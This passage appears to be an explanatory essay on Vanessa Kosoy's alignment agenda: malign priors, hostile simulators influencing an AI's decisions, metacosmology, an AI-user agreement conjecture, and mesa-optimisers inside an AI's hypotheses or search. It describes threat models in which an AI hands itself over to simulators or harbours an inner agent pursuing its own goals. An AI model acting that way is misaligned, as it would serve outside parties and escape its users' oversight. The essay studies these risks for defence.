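In a vote weighted by probability, simulators with 4.8% of the votes can decide a close contest. If ordinary hypotheses with 48% of the votes favour plan A and others with 47.2% favour plan B, the simulators choose between A and B. They can't outvote a united majority, so they can't get a takeover if all the ordinary hypotheses rank it last.

The starting odds in this example are mild, and the filter improves them by a factor of 80, or about 6.3 bits. Kosoy told Filan that a simpler bridge rule might save simulators a hundred bits. Odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 in their favor would still be about $2^{94}$ to 1 after filtering. A filter this accurate is useful only if something else, such as the physicalist way of writing hypotheses, has already removed most of the simulators' advantage.

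The classifier's errors may also be correlated. Suppose an earlier AI wrote most of the new AI's code, and the classifier mistakes that earlier AI for a hostile alien. Every accurate account of the new AI's origin includes the earlier one, so the new AI would discard them all and be left only with accounts in which it is simulated. Simulators who know what the classifier looks for could also try to resemble humans, and simulators descended from humans might be classified as human without trying.

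### Simulators that the AI could create

An AI might try to choose its own creators by building them. For example, it could build a successor that runs a million simulations of the AI's first day. It could then reason that it is probably in one of these simulations, and that the successor is therefore its creator. But PreDCA identifies precursors before assuming anything about the AI's policy, so nothing the AI might build, including the successor, can be a precursor.

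Simulators might run the AI only if they expect it to obey them. Their decision then depends on the AI's policy, but they would exist whatever the AI did, so the AI can still detect them as precursors.

### How likely is a simulation?

The universal prior gives one way to estimate the odds of being in a simulation. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) applies it to a case in which a scientist has scanned a philosopher's brain and simulated it. The philosopher and the copy talk by video call, but neither can prove that they are the original. Each is in a room with a red door and a blue door. If the original leaves through the red door, they collect a large reward, but if the copy does, it dies under torture. If they leave through the blue door, the original stays poor and the copy dies painlessly. The torture would be much worse than the reward is good, so at even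 odds of being the original or the copy, the philosopher should choose blue.

Leuenberger considers the shortest program that would output the structure of the philosopher's conscious experience. The program must compute the history of the universe, find the philosopher's mind in it, translate the physical events there into a description of what the mind is computing, and derive the experience from this description. Most of this takes about the same number of bits for the original as for the copy, but the translation doesn't. In a brain, the movements of electric charge are already close to a description of what the neurons are doing. In a computer, the program has to interpret binary currents through layers of software before it reaches the simulated neurons. If this takes $\delta$ extra bits, the odds of being the original are

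$$2^{\delta} : 1$$

A difference of 20 bits would give odds of about a million to one. If the reward is worth 1 and the torture −1,000, the red door is worth about −500 at even odds but 0.999 at a million to one. Leuenberger expects the difference to be far larger because software is complicated. The philosopher therefore chooses the red door and takes the money. The decision would be harder if the copy ran on neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits work more like neurons.

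The translation is a kind of bridge rule, and in this example it counts against the simulation. But Leuenberger's scientist made no effort to keep the translation short. In the attack that Kosoy described to Filan, hostile simulators write their simulation's output into something like electron spins, which basic physics can describe in few bits. By the same calculation, their victims would then conclude that they were simulated. Leuenberger's argument is therefore reassuring only about simulators who aren't trying to influence the prior.

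An agent that follows the theory of Kosoy and Appel wouldn't need to know which copy it was. The universe runs the same deliberation in both rooms, so the agent's choice takes effect in both. Choosing red would bring one reward and one death by torture, so an agent that cares more about avoiding that death than getting the reward would choose blue.

Kosoy has suggested a field called "metacosmology" that would study potential simulators. It would cover which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life, what that life tends to want, how its civilisations develop, and what resources they have. The answers would give a probability distribution over specific simulation hypotheses.

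It is hard to tell even whether a universe with simple laws could produce intelligent life. In one discussion, commenters considered the Game of Life with a random starting pattern. Such a grid settles into "ash", a field of fixed and oscillating debris. Self-replicating patterns would probably invade the ash eventually, perhaps after an exponentially long time. It is unclear whether intelligence could evolve there, partly because patterns can hardly change their speed in a controlled way. One commenter argued that if a simpler universe than ours could produce intelligent life, we would probably be living in it. Another replied that which universe is simplest depends on the programming language. Simulators don't need a simpler universe, though, because they gain most of their advantage by targeting only important decisions.

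Kosoy warns that knowledge of metacosmology could be dangerous. Potential simulators can't easily blackmail someone who doesn't know what the simulators want, so people who study the subject would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. How much an AI knows about metacosmology also determines how much risk it poses through simulators' influence. A superintelligent AI might work out a great deal about simulators even if nobody wanted it to.

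In principle, designers could use metacosmology to construct an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses from the start. An AI with this prior would serve its apparent makers even if it were in a simulation. Kosoy's 2014 precaution was the reverse, a prior that strongly favours a virtual world over the real one. Kosoy thinks an atheist prior might be very difficult to build. The designers would need a formal way to distinguish simulations from all other universes that contain computers, and they would have to get it right before switching the AI on.

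### When an AI and its user must agree

Kosoy hopes a mathematical theorem will make the filter unnecessary. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

Kosoy told Filan that a malign prior is a failure of this kind of agreement. Anna and the AI may see the same evidence, yet the AI concludes that it is in a simulation and Anna doesn't. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because their priors are only superficially the same, since a Cartesian agent's prior is about its own actions and observations. Simulators have a strong reason to target an AI that is about to become powerful, but much less reason to target Anna. The simulation hypothesis might therefore save 100 bits in explaining what the AI sees but none in explaining what Anna sees.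 If both came to believe they were in simulations, each would probably expect to be the one the simulators were interested in.

Physicalist agents shouldn't have this problem. If simulators want to reproduce everything the AI experiences, and the AI watches Anna closely, they have to simulate Anna too. A physicalist Anna expects to find herself wherever the universe runs her mind, even in a simulation built to deceive the AI. So she and the AI should assign about the same probability to being in a simulation.

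In 2022, Kosoy conjectured that, under five conditions, two physicalist agents will converge to compatible beliefs, no matter how complicated it is to translate between their points of view.

| Condition | Does it hold for the AI and Anna? |
|---|---|
| They share a physical universe | Yes |
| Each can see what the other sees | Roughly, if they start out in a room with a screen and a camera |
| Neither has a privileged place in the universe | Only if Anna also reasons as a physicalist |
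| They start with similar priors | Unclear, since nobody knows Anna's prior |
| They have similar utility functions (Kosoy isn't sure this is necessary) | Only if the AI has already learned what Anna wants |

If the conjecture is true, the AI will converge to hypotheses that contain Anna, identify her as the user, and are compatible with her beliefs, apart from differences that come from the AI's better reasoning. The AI would then keep a hostile hypothesis only if Anna should believe it too, and even under that hypothesis it would be serving Anna, so nobody would need to build a classifier that recognises simulators.

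This fits the definition of alignment in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, under which an aligned AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. An AI that starts from Anna's beliefs can still form more accurate ones by using evidence that she doesn't have.

The argument protects a pointer to the AI's user much better than a pointer to its makers, since Anna and the AI might agree that simulators made the AI. Even an AI that serves Anna could hand itself over to the simulators if she and the AI both expected her to be rewarded for it.

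If the fifth condition is necessary, the argument may be circular. The AI needs accurate beliefs to learn what Anna wants, but the theorem would guarantee accurate beliefs only if the AI already wanted the same things. The theorem would be consistent with an AI that shares both her beliefs and her goals, and also with one that shares neither.

Kosoy hopes to escape the circle in the way that two FairBots do. A FairBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If $P$ is provable, each will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and $P$ will be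 true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable, and the FairBots do cooperate. Kosoy has offered this only as a vague analogy, without a corresponding argument for an AI and its user.

In the 2023 version, the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This version doesn't mention utility functions and is still informal. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs" has to refer to how the agents behave. Nobody has published a proof. Kosoy's later review of the agenda doesn't list one, though it does list new work on quantum mechanics, learning algorithms and multi-agent bargaining.

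A proof might not apply to human users anyway, because Kosoy is unsure whether to model people as physicalists. If people are Cartesian agents, one alternative is a "transcartesian" AI, which would treat the user's point of view as privileged instead of its own. Kosoy has only an early sketch of how this would work. The AI's prior may also differ from the user's, perhaps as much as two universal priors based on different machines differ from each other. Enough evidence would correct for this if the AI could recover from every mistake, but some mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy thinks the difference may not be critical, or that the AI could rely more on the prior it infers for the user.

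### Agents inside the AI's own reasoning

Kosoy argues that the same approach solves inner alignment, the problem of keeping a learning system from developing goals of its own. Training sometimes produces a mesa-optimiser, a program that is itself an optimiser and whose goals may differ from those it was supposed to learn.

A model-based AI learns hypotheses about the world, then uses them to calculate what to do. Kosoy suspects that the calculation can't produce a mesa-optimiser because it involves no learning. A mesa-optimiser would therefore have to be part of a hypothesis, and Kosoy argues that any plausible physicalist hypothesis containing one would look like a hostile simulation. If so, the filter or the agreement theorem would exclude it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* claims that Kosoy's protocol is the only one with "a story for robust inner alignment", though it also describes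 the protocol as informal.

Many deep-learning systems don't separate learning from planning. For example, a system may learn the value of each situation directly from rewards. Kosoy would treat these learned values as part of the hypothesis. But a table or neural network that assigns values to situations doesn't describe a universe, so it is unclear how the AI could search it for precursors.

The AI may also run a dangerous program on its computer while trying to work something out. Kosoy at first thought the filter would cover this case, because a malign hypothesis would have to persuade the AI to run the program. Kosoy later proposed giving the AI a prior under which the vast majority of programs are harmless. The AI has to be willing to run programs without being overconfident that they are safe, and the designers can make this easier by hardening the computer.

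Soto objected that a mesa-optimiser could also arise in the procedure that searches for hypotheses. A search that tried every hypothesis would be too simple to contain an agent. But a realistic AI might search using complicated heuristics, and an agent inside them could select hypotheses that served its own goals. For instance, it could favour a slightly inaccurate model of Anna that led the AI to do something the agent wanted.

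Kosoy replied that the AI won't use heuristics of this kind, that its algorithm will converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, and that researchers will have proved this or at least conjectured it. Such guarantees already exist for some simpler learning algorithms. Soto accepted this answer, but nobody has an algorithm like this for hypotheses about whole universes. Kosoy believes that deep learning has undiscovered theoretical guarantees. Researchers would have to find these guarantees and modify them, or invent a different algorithm. They would also need to know how quickly the algorithm converges, since the AI could do something irreversible before it converges.

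Soto also doubted that any method could remove every hostile hypothesis from such a vast search. The AI's hypotheses determine its actions, so the space of hypotheses might be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI. In that case, finding safe hypotheses could be as hard as the original problem of finding a safe AI. Kosoy answered that a large variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. Cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack within their model, given assumptions about which computations are hard. Soto agreed with this too. But cryptographers can define precisely what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, whereas Kosoy has yet to turn the agreement argument into a theorem.
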